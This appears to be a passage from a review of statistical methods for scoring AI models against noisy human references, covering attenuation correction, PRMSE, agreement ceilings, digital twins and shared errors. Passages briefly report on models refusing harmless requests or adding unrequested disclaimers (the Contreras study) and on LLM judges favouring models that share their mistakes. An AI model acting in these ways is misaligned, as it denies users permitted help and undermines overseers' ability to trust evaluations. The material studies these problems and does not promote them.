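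Corrected correlations can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.75 becomes 1.04 when the reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.75. Related errors, reliability estimates that are too low, or chance can cause this. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic amounts of noise, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Some researchers cut impossible values back to 1, but this leaves overestimates below 1 uncorrected.

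Correction also widens the margin of error. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026) gives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities as well as in the correlation. If $r$ is the observed correlation, $a$ and $b$ are the reliabilities, and $s_r$, $s_a$ and $s_b$ are their standard errors, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_r^2}{ab} + \frac{r^2}{4ab}\left(\frac{s_a^2}{a^2} + \frac{s_b^2}{b^2}\right).$$

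With 25 people, an observed correlation of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.15. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.03, the corrected correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.95. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the first term, the sampling error in the observed correlation. The second term, the uncertainty in the reliabilities, matters more when they are low and poorly known. Published studies rarely report the reliabilities' standard errors, $s_a$ and $s_b$, and calculating them from alpha requires strong assumptions, including that the questions on each scale are interchangeable.

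### Do models exaggerate how traits go together?

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, used the correction to explain a surprising result. They gave language models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-question Big Five inventory. The models then role-played each participant and answered nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. The participants had also answered all nine themselves.

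For each pair of scales, Liu and colleagues calculated one correlation from the people's answers and another from the model's. They then fitted a line to predict the model's correlations from the people's. For Google's Gemini 2.5, the line fitted closely (R² = 0.92) and had a slope of 1.42, so two scales that correlated at 0.30 among people correlated at roughly 0.43 in the model's answers. All the language models tested had slopes above 1, so they seemed to exaggerate how strongly traits go together.

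Liu and colleagues argue that the models look extreme because human answers are noisy. The average alpha was 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the models. After they corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the slopes clustered around 1. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.75, their observed correlation is roughly 0.75 of the true one. Applying that factor to Gemini's slope among the nine target questionnaires alone reduces it from 1.41 to 1.06.

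This adjustment corrects only the human correlations. Correcting the model's correlations too, using its alpha of 0.87, would raise the 1.06 back to about 1.22. So the exaggeration disappears only if the model's answers need no correction.

Two further checks give the noise explanation weaker support than Liu and colleagues suggest. Among 309 people who had not rushed their answers, they found correlations 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample, which is in the right direction but far short of 1.42. They also added random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. Spearman's formula implies such a fall whatever made the slope high.

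The regression's high slope suggests another explanation. A regression that predicts every scale from the same 20 answers leaves out whatever is specific to each scale, so its predictions correlate with each other more strongly than the real scores do. A language model working from the same 20 answers may do the same. In that case, some of what it leaves out is real variation between people rather than noise.

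A model can produce realistic correlations between scales without predicting individuals well. Gemini's predictions correlated with people's actual scores at only 0.37 on average. Correcting for a human reliability of 0.75 raises that to about 0.43.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, got a different result from a similar experiment. They had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales. They gave the model only a student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six, repeating this for each questionnaire. They tested 14 variants of two open-weight model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and always used the model's most probable answer, which removes run-to-run noise. Correlations in the smallest models' answers were weaker than those in the students' answers, while correlations in the larger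 models' answers were stronger.

When Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations between whole questionnaires, the six variants with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. When they corrected the correlations between subscales instead, the result depended on which subscales they kept:

| Scales included | Number of scales | Pairs compared | Corrected slopes | Mean |
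|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subscales | 16 | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 12 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 9 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 5 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| Whole questionnaires | 7 | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

The models understate the correlations between traits in the first row and exaggerate them in the last. The difference comes mainly from subscales with only two questions, four of which have alphas between 0.30 and 0.60. Alpha is unstable for such short scales and probably too low here. If two subscales each have an alpha of 0.30, the correction turns an observed correlation of 0.20 into 0.67. Alphas that are too low therefore make the corrected human correlations too strong, so the models' correlations look weak by comparison.

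Hsu and colleagues trust the last two rows more because the alphas behind them are higher or come from more questions. But the fourth row is based on ten pairs of subscales, and dropping the others changes which traits are compared as well as how reliable the scales are. The last row uses one alpha for a questionnaire that covers all of the Big Five and another for one that mixes good and bad moods, although alpha is meant for questions about a single trait. The exaggeration may well be real, but its size depends heavily on which reliabilities are used.

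Their other finding does not depend on that choice. The median intercept of the fitted lines across the 14 variants was 0.10, so scales that are unrelated among people tended to have a mildly positive correlation in the models' answers. Correcting for attenuation divides each human correlation by a number below 1. This moves nonzero correlations away from zero but leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so noise in the students' answers can't explain the positive intercept.

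Chance is an unlikely explanation too. Hsu and colleagues randomly split the students into two halves 2,000 times and compared the halves with each other. Both models they checked had intercepts above the range for people. The models may tend to agree with whatever statement they see, or the prompt format may encourage consistent answers, but the experiment did not test either idea.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree about slopes. Hsu and colleagues point to their rotating design, which covers relationships that Big Five answers alone may not determine. They also tested much smaller models.

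### Can noisy ratings explain a weak correlation?

Contreras used the correction to check whether noise in the reference could explain a weak correlation. The study tested whether language models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior. Twenty-five models completed a questionnaire about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, which gave them scores on five traits. Each model then answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on the same traits, and each model's average rating served as the reference.

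The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18). Perhaps the raters were too inconsistent for any questionnaire to predict their ratings.

Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and adjusting the result for the full number of ratings. The reliabilities ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. Given these values and the questionnaire's stability from run to run, the highest correlation that even a perfect questionnaire could reach ranged from 0.55 to 0.78.

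| Trait | Observed correlation (95% interval) | Reliability of ratings | Highest possible | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

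Noise in the ratings does not explain the weak correlations for four of the five traits. Correcting for noise multiplies an observed correlation by at most about 1.8 here, so a correlation near zero stays small. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people agreed most about which models were guarded, yet the models' own accounts did not match those ratings.

Verbosity might be an exception, but the evidence is weak. Even if the cap of 0.56 is exactly right, dividing both ends of verbosity's interval by it gives a range from −0.32 to 1.25. With only 25 models, the data can't rule out a moderate relationship for some of the other traits either. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

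The study also shows why the reliability has to match the unit of analysis. Two people rating a single response often disagreed, and the reliabilities for single responses ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. But the correlations compare whole models, with a median of 37 ratings per model, so the correction should use the reliabilities of the models' average ratings. When Contreras narrowed the ratings of responsiveness to the four prompts designed to bring it out, the reliability fell to −0.01. The formula can't correct a correlation with that reference, because it would require the square root of a negative number.

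### PRMSE: predicting the true score

Because a correlation ignores constant shifts, a machine that marks every essay two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the human marks. Researchers in educational testing therefore use a measure called *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE), which also adjusts for noise in the reference:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (\text{machine score} - \text{true score})^2}{\text{variance of true scores}}.$$

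An essay's true score is the average mark it would get from infinitely many raters. A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts true scores exactly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Replacing true scores with one rater's marks in the PRMSE formula would give the ordinary R².

Nobody can observe a true score, but *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate both parts of the fraction when some essays have marks from two raters. Suppose two people have marked every essay.

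1. Square the difference between the two marks on each essay, average the squares, and halve the result. If the average is 0.60, the error variance of a single rater is 0.30.
2. The average of two marks has half that error variance, 0.15. If these averages have a variance of 0.70 across essays, the true scores have a variance of 0.70 − 0.15, or 0.55.
3. Average the squared differences between the machine's scores and the two-rater averages. If this comes to 0.26, then 0.15 of it is the raters' noise, and the machine's own squared error is 0.11.
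4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.11/0.55, or 0.80.

Without the adjustment, R² against the two-rater averages would be 1 − 0.26/0.70, or 0.63. Against one rater's marks it would be about 0.52.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated essays, for which they knew the true scores. They created groups of raters whose marks correlated with one another at 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the group, and compared the same machine scores with pairs of raters from each group. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across the pairs, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. When they compared different machines with raters of different quality, PRMSE ranked the machines correctly and the usual measures often did not. Correlation can also be misleading even against the true scores, since the worst machines correlated with them at 0.71 but had an R² of about zero.

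Only some of the essays need a second mark, provided that evaluators choose them at random. Loukina and colleagues recommend double-marking at least 1,000 essays, or perhaps 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. The number of double-marked essays matters rather than their share of the total. With 100 double-marked essays and inconsistent raters, some estimates of PRMSE came out around 1.6. PRMSE cannot exceed 1, so such an estimate means that the sample is too small.

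Evaluators have since applied PRMSE to generative AI. For example, *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) used it to evaluate models that grade school work. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a 2023 report from the Educational Testing Service, found no established PRMSE threshold above which a machine's scores are good enough to use.

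PRMSE relies on much the same assumptions as Spearman's formula. Raters' errors must average zero and must not depend on the essay. The simulated raters met these conditions by design, so the simulation can't show what happens when some essays are harder to mark than others. If every rater gives long essays an extra point, that point becomes part of the true score. A machine that also rewards length then gets a higher PRMSE than one that judges only the writing.

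## Whether human agreement is a ceiling for a model

Many researchers treat the agreement between two human raters as the highest score that a model can reach. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this their main hypothesis. Their classifiers nearly matched the agreement between human annotators on three datasets and fell short of it on three others. These results are consistent with a ceiling, but also with classifiers that weren't yet good enough to exceed human agreement.

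The belief that human agreement is a ceiling affects how researchers spend money. If it were true, a model that reached human agreement would have nothing left to learn from the dataset. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) gives the example of SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings of word similarity. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built it in 2015 partly because the best software had already reached human agreement on older collections. Richie and colleagues argue that the older collections could have stayed in use.

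### Two raters and a perfect judge

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Each is right in 80 of them, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 cases and both are wrong in 4, so they agree in 68. A perfect model agrees with each rater in the 80 cases that rater gets right. This is 12 points above the supposed ceiling of human agreement, because the model makes no errors of its own.

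Under the assumptions of the earlier 100-case example, a model only has to be more accurate than the raters to agree with them more than they agree with each other. Raters who are right 80% of the time agree with each other in 68% of cases. By the formula from that example, a model with accuracy $m$ agrees with either of them in a share $0.2 + 0.6m$ of cases, which is more than 68% when $m$ is more than 80%.

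The real ceiling for a model with independent errors is the raters' own accuracy, $r$. If two raters are equally accurate and agree in a share $a$ of cases, then

$$r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For $a = 0.68$ this gives 0.80. The relationship is simpler for kappa. If half the cases are positive and the raters err equally often in both directions, their kappa with each other is 0.36, and a perfect model's kappa with either of them is 0.60, the square root of 0.36. Correlations follow the same square-root rule, so a perfect predictor could reach 0.89 against the earlier questionnaire, even though two sittings of it correlate at only 0.80.

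All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters give the same wrong answers on 20 of 100 cases, they agree with each other on all 100, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on only 80. A model that had learned to make the same errors could match the human agreement rate.

### Simulated annotators and real systems

Boguslav and Cohen had already looked for evidence of a ceiling in 2017. According to Richie and colleagues, neither the pair nor a professional literature search service found any. The pair did find 20 systems, described in six papers, that outperformed the agreement between annotators on tasks ranging from recognising medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies. These counterexamples disprove a strict ceiling, but they don't show how often models exceed human agreement.

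Richie and colleagues then ran a simulation to show how it happens. Each case has a number $x$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and each annotator says yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Two annotators both label the same 100 test cases. Each also labels 500 training cases, and those 1,000 labels are used to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

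The model agrees with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other because it is consistent. On a case with $x = 1$, each annotator says yes 73% of the time, so the two annotators agree 61% of the time. A model that always says yes to such a case agrees with each annotator 73% of the time. The simulation has no correct answers, so this higher agreement doesn't reflect greater accuracy. A kappa of 0.35 is about the best that any classifier could achieve against annotators this noisy. The square-root rule gives a slightly higher limit, $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.40$, because it assumes that all cases are equally hard.

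The simulation gave the same result for F1, a common score for yes-or-no labels. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a labeller's positives that the reference also calls positive, with *recall*, the share of the reference's positives that the labeller finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The model's F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58.

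A second set of simulations was less favourable to the model. Richie and colleagues made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying yes, hid some of their information from the model, and in half the runs made the model's answers noisy too. The model still beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, including the one they considered realistic, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds and the model lacked one minor clue. All eight losses came when the model lacked some of the annotators' information, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy. Because Richie and colleagues chose the settings, these counts don't show how often a model would beat human agreement in practice.

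Differences between the annotators helped the model exceed human agreement. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, a model trained on both learns a threshold between theirs and agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. But a compromise between two opinions may be no closer to the truth than either, so exceeding human agreement does not prove a model is more accurate than its annotators.

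Low human agreement is still a warning sign. In the first simulation, the model tended to score higher in repetitions where annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48. *SemClinBr*, a paper on labelling Portuguese clinical notes, quotes a similar view from Roberts and colleagues, who regard agreement as an indication of a task's difficulty rather than an upper bound.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

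People don't always agree with themselves either, and some evaluators use people's consistency with their own earlier answers as the ceiling. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a Big Five personality inventory, and took part in several experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read each transcript and answered the same questions as if it were that person.

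The simulations matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, and the people repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues divided the first number by the second and reported a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85, where 1 means that a simulation predicts people's answers as well as they repeat them.

A good enough model can have a normalised accuracy above 1. Suppose someone has a settled answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Their answers from two sittings match if they give the settled answer both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or the other answer both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so self-agreement is 82%. A model that always gives the settled answer matches either sitting 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

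How far the ceiling lies above self-agreement depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across the questions. If someone gives their most likely answer to a question with probability $p$, the best possible prediction matches their answer with probability $p$, and their self-agreement is between $p^2$ and $p$. Over a whole survey, the ceiling therefore lies between self-agreement and its square root, here between 81% and 90%. The simulations reached between 76% and 85% of that ceiling. The 85% figure holds only if every answer is either completely settled or a pure toss-up. The calculation also assumes that the two sittings are independent, so both limits on the ceiling are too high if people remembered their first answers.

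Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test how well models predict brain activity. They compare a model's score with a "noise ceiling", an estimate of how much of the recorded response any model could predict. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that standard estimates can be too low, which makes a model look closer to the limit than it is. The true ceiling is also lower for a model of what most brains have in common than for a model of particular recordings, which can also predict individual people's quirks.

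### How much of the score is about the individual

Normalised accuracy also gives credit for easy answers. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised their study using Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. They now report self-agreement beside the simulations' accuracy instead of dividing by it. They also include the score for giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Dividing these results by self-agreement, as in the first version, shows how generous the ratio was:

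| Method | Answers matched | Divided by self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Simulation based on the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of settled answers | 79.5% to 89.2% | 1.00 to 1.12 |

A ratio of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that uses no information about the person scores 0.75. With the interview, the model closes half of the gap between that baseline and self-agreement, and between a third and a half of the gap to the real ceiling.

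Correlations can similarly make a model look more accurate than it is. For the Big Five, Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the five simulated ones. A simulation given only demographic facts reached 0.73, yet its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample's average scores. The correlation was probably high because many people have broadly similar profiles, such as higher agreeableness than neuroticism, so a typical profile correlates well with most of them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports correlations within a person's answers separately from correlations across people on the same task, and only the latter test whether a model can distinguish high scorers from low scorers.

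With the interview, the Big Five correlation rose to 0.83. The revised study uses Spearman's correction, which raises this to 0.85. The first version divided correlations by the retest correlation rather than by its square root. That makes little difference here because the retest correlation was 0.95, but it would exaggerate the result for a less reliable measure.

The economic games, in which participants could win real money, gave the weakest results. The first version reported a normalised correlation of 0.66. In the revised study, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever information the model was given about the participants. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. None of the prompted simulations predicted individuals better than the average did.

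Other studies of "digital twins" (simulations of particular people) use similar benchmarks. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and repeated a set of experiments in a fourth wave. It compares the twins' accuracy with both people's consistency across waves and random guessing.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared digital twins with the people they imitated. In a study of how people rate their quantitative and intuitive skills, the twins' average scores were close to the people's, but the twins varied less than the people did. Twins built only from demographics resembled a generic respondent more than the real person. Park and colleagues replicated this with 200 of their participants. Simulations based on demographics matched the real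 person's answers 61% of the time and the answers of a generic simulation given no personal information 75% of the time. Simulations given both the person's interview and their other survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

A simulated sample as a whole can also look unlike a human one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) trained classifiers to separate real survey respondents from synthetic ones made by 37 language models. Given one real and one synthetic respondent, the classifiers would correctly rank which was more likely to be real about 99% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) instead tests how useful digital twins are. It hides between 10% and 75% of the human answers in 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 data, then checks whether the twins' predictions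 can restore the lost precision. This test is more informative than any ratio to self-agreement for a researcher who wants to survey fewer people.

### Scores on contested X-rays

Human agreement may not cap a model's score, but disagreement within a panel still limits what the score can show. Elangovan and colleagues generalize the earlier point about panels that split three to two. They assume that if a share $p$ of a panel chose the majority label, another expert will choose it with probability $p$, so that expert's expected accuracy is $p$. The chance that an expert matches at least 80 of 100 labels is about 1 in 60,000 if $p$ is 0.6 and 99% if $p$ is 0.9.

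The expected F1 also depends on $m$, the share of cases that the majority calls positive:

$$F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}.$$

Rare findings give very low F1 scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays are positive according to the majority, and an expert agrees with the majority on 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. The expert flags 9 of the 10 positives but also 99 of the 990 negatives, so only 9 of the 108 flags match the majority. The expert's F1 is 0.15, but it would be 0.90 if half the X-rays were positive.

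Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, using the panel of five radiologists and the three others described earlier. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini, all of which newer models have since replaced. These are the results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes:

| Panel's votes | X-rays | Gemini 3, F1 | Radiologists, F1 | Gemini 3, accuracy | Radiologists, accuracy |
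|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 72% | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 77% | 90% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 62% | 67% |
| All | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 72% | 93% |

On images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists led both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 by over 22 F1 points. On the 50 images where it split three to two, the four models averaged an F1 of 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72. But the majority saw a device in 58% of those 50, so someone who said yes every time would get an F1 of 0.73, slightly above the radiologists. The radiologists also still had higher accuracy than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 on these images, so the models' higher average F1 doesn't mean they are better at difficult X-rays.

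Pooling all 500 images shrinks the F1 gap for support devices to 15 points, which is still obvious. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pooling nearly eliminates the gap. Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68 on all the images, but they scored 0.35 and 0.70 on the unanimous ones. F1 depends heavily on the positive cases, and 145 of the 151 images that the majority called positive came from split panels. On those images the labels were noisy and the radiologists' own scores were low, so the pooled F1 is a poor measure of performance on the clear cases. However, the 35-point gap on the unanimous images is uncertain, because only six of them were positive. Accuracy on the same images was 91% for Gemini 3 and 98% for the radiologists.

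The same pattern appears in larger datasets. In one version of MNLI, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four language models scored between 50% and 61% on 1,599 items where only three of five annotators agreed, and between 69% and 89% on 5,759 unanimous items. The contested items separated the models less clearly, but an 11-point spread over 1,599 items is much too large to be chance. So enough contested labels can still distinguish good models from bad ones. Results from about 200,000 mammograms are weaker evidence about human experts, because no independent doctor was available and the "human" scores came from the labels that made up the answer key.

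Elangovan and colleagues, who see their results as a reply to Richie and colleagues, argue that when experts split 60 to 40, any classifier has an expected accuracy of 60%, and that a model's lead over humans may be chance. But chance can't explain an advantage that Richie and colleagues found on average over 100 repetitions. The 60% figure also assumes that the classifier votes like a typical expert. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of X-ray positive, and we draw five of them at random as a panel. A model that always says positive matches the panel's majority 68% of the time, whereas a sixth radiologist matches it only 54% of the time. Richie and colleagues are therefore right that a consistent model can do better than people, although neither will score highly on such cases, as Elangovan and colleagues point out.

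When experts don't score highly, Elangovan and colleagues advise reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with each group's number of cases, number of labels per case and share of positives. For yes-or-no tasks, they would not judge a model solely on a pooled score if that score is below 80%. Grouping cases by agreement requires several labels per case, since a single label leaves the level of agreement unknown. They also warn that a label is still uncertain after a third doctor settles a disagreement between two others, because a different third doctor might have settled it the other way.

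The unanimous group gives the clearest comparison, but it probably contains mostly easy cases. A model that reads difficult X-rays better than radiologists do would have its advantage mainly in the split groups, where the majority label is least trustworthy.

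## When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

In the 100-case example, a model that was right in 90 cases and a reference that was right in 80 agreed on 74, because their errors were independent. If their errors overlapped more or less than by chance, they could agree on anywhere from 70 to 90 cases with the same accuracies.

### From 70 to 90

The reference is wrong in 20 cases and the model in 10. Suppose both are wrong in $b$ cases. On yes-or-no questions they agree in those cases, and they disagree wherever only one of them is wrong, so

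$$\text{agreements} = 100 - (20-b) - (10-b) = 70 + 2b.$$

The overlap $b$ can be anything from 0 to 10, because the model makes only ten errors.

| Overlap | Both wrong | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The model is never wrong where the reference is | 0 | 70 |
| Independent errors | 2 | 74 |
| Half of the model's errors coincide with the reference's | 5 | 80 |
| All of the model's errors coincide with the reference's | 10 | 90 |

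A perfect model would score 80%. A model that makes ten errors gets the same score if five of them match the reference's errors, and a higher score if more do.

A worse model can also score much higher than a better one. Suppose a second model is right in 78 of 100 cases and shares 18 of its 22 errors with the reference. It disagrees with the reference only on its other 4 errors and the reference's other 2, so it scores 94%. The first model is 12 points more accurate but scores 74% if its errors are independent of the reference's.

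The overlap can also be written as a correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for the errors of any two judges:

$$\text{both wrong} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the score is $0.74 + 0.24\rho$. A correlation of 0.25 is enough for the model to score as high as a perfect one.

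### Learning from the same raters

A model trained on someone's labels can learn that person's systematic errors, such as treating all sarcasm as harmless, and repeat them on test cases the same person labelled. It can't learn to copy random slips, because nothing in the case predicts them.

This may have happened with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or EEGs. Experts who judge whether an EEG is normal typically agree on 82% to 88% of recordings. The best software had reached 89.8% on TUAB, a set of recordings from Temple University Hospital, and some researchers suspected a ceiling near 90%. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) then reported 99.0%, with two or three errors on 276 test recordings.

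Their explanation is that one team labelled TUAB by consensus, and a model can learn to reproduce that team's judgment even where other experts would disagree. They also note that the team chose which recordings to include. On AutoTUAB, a larger and more varied collection labelled from clinicians' written reports, their model was about 87% accurate, close to the usual agreement between experts. Some of that drop probably comes from using a simpler model, since an earlier model of similar design scored 93.3% on TUAB.

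The choice of recordings may matter more than the team's habits. According to the curators of a later release, the team's labels for the test recordings all match the clinicians' reports. If so, learning the team's own quirks can't have helped the model much on that test.

### Ratings of classroom teaching

Sometimes a cue in the material misleads both the raters and the model. If raters give a teacher's explanations higher marks when the class is lively, a model can score well by measuring liveliness.

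Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, found signs that models and human raters make the same mistakes when rating American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. Sixty-three trained raters had watched videos and scored 13 aspects of the teaching. Hardy trained language models on transcripts to predict the ratings, then compared the models with a randomly chosen human rater on lessons they had not been trained on. The correlation between two human raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect. The correlation between the models and a human rater ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, and was higher than the correlation between two humans on all 13 aspects.

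These models did better than people by the usual standard, but none of their correlations exceeded the square root of the human figure, so greater consistency could explain the whole lead. Shared errors could also produce these correlations, and the correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

Hardy therefore calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, as opposed to the lesson, the part of the lesson or the rater. These are the results for the four aspects that Hardy examined most closely, along with those for an older GPT model that other researchers had prompted but not trained for the task:

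| Aspect | Human raters | Trained models | Prompted GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Correcting students' errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The trained models' ratings of explanations matched human ratings of the same lesson well, but carried no information about which teachers generally explain things better. Hardy suspects the models had learned patterns of speech that go with high ratings but have little to do with the quality of explanations. The models did better than people on imprecise language.

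A second test compared a human's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of *another lesson by the same teacher*, so a cue that appeared in only one lesson couldn't raise both ratings. After correcting for attenuation, Hardy judged the trained models to be as good as people at rating imprecise language and error correction but worse at rating explanations, and considered the result for students' reasoning unclear.

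Neither test can detect an error that recurs across a teacher's lessons. Hardy found racial bias in both human and model ratings, and on one of the 13 aspects every trained model rated Black teachers more harshly than white teachers. If raters and a model both mark down the same teachers every time, the model does better on both tests. Hardy acknowledges that a bias shared by the raters would pass into the models.

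### Answer keys written by language models

Hospitals have far more scans than experts can label, but most scans come with a radiologist's written report. Researchers can have a language model turn the reports into labels, then use those labels to test software that reads the scans. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how errors in those labels affect the test results.

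When a disease is rare, a low rate of false alarms in the labels can make perfect software look poor. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease. A labeller that finds all of them but also flags 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients produces 1,900 positive labels. Perfect software flags only the 1,000 patients who are ill, so its apparent sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. The study's abstract gives that figure for a labeller that flags 5% of healthy patients, but such a labeller would give 69%. When 90% of patients have the disease, cases the labeller misses reduce apparent specificity in the same way.

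If the software also makes errors, the result depends on the overlap. In one of the simulated settings, 30% of patients have the disease, the labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the software has 80% for both:

| | True value | Least overlap | Independent errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62% | 68% | 91% |
| Specificity | 80% | 74% | 77% | 89% |

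These values follow from the study's definitions. Its diagram gives 81.6% and 95.2% at maximum overlap because it divides by the number of cases the software called positive or negative, instead of the number with positive or negative labels.

Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that faulty labels usually make software look worse than it is. That holds in their random trials because the software and the labeller make errors independently. If developers train the software on labels from the same language model that supplies the reference labels, the software and the model may make many of the same errors, which can make the software look better than it is.

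Something similar happens when a language model judges other models' answers using its own knowledge of what is correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the judge rated the worse model higher. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

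Goel and colleagues studied nine judges and 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The adjustment is imperfect because the researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked free-text answers.

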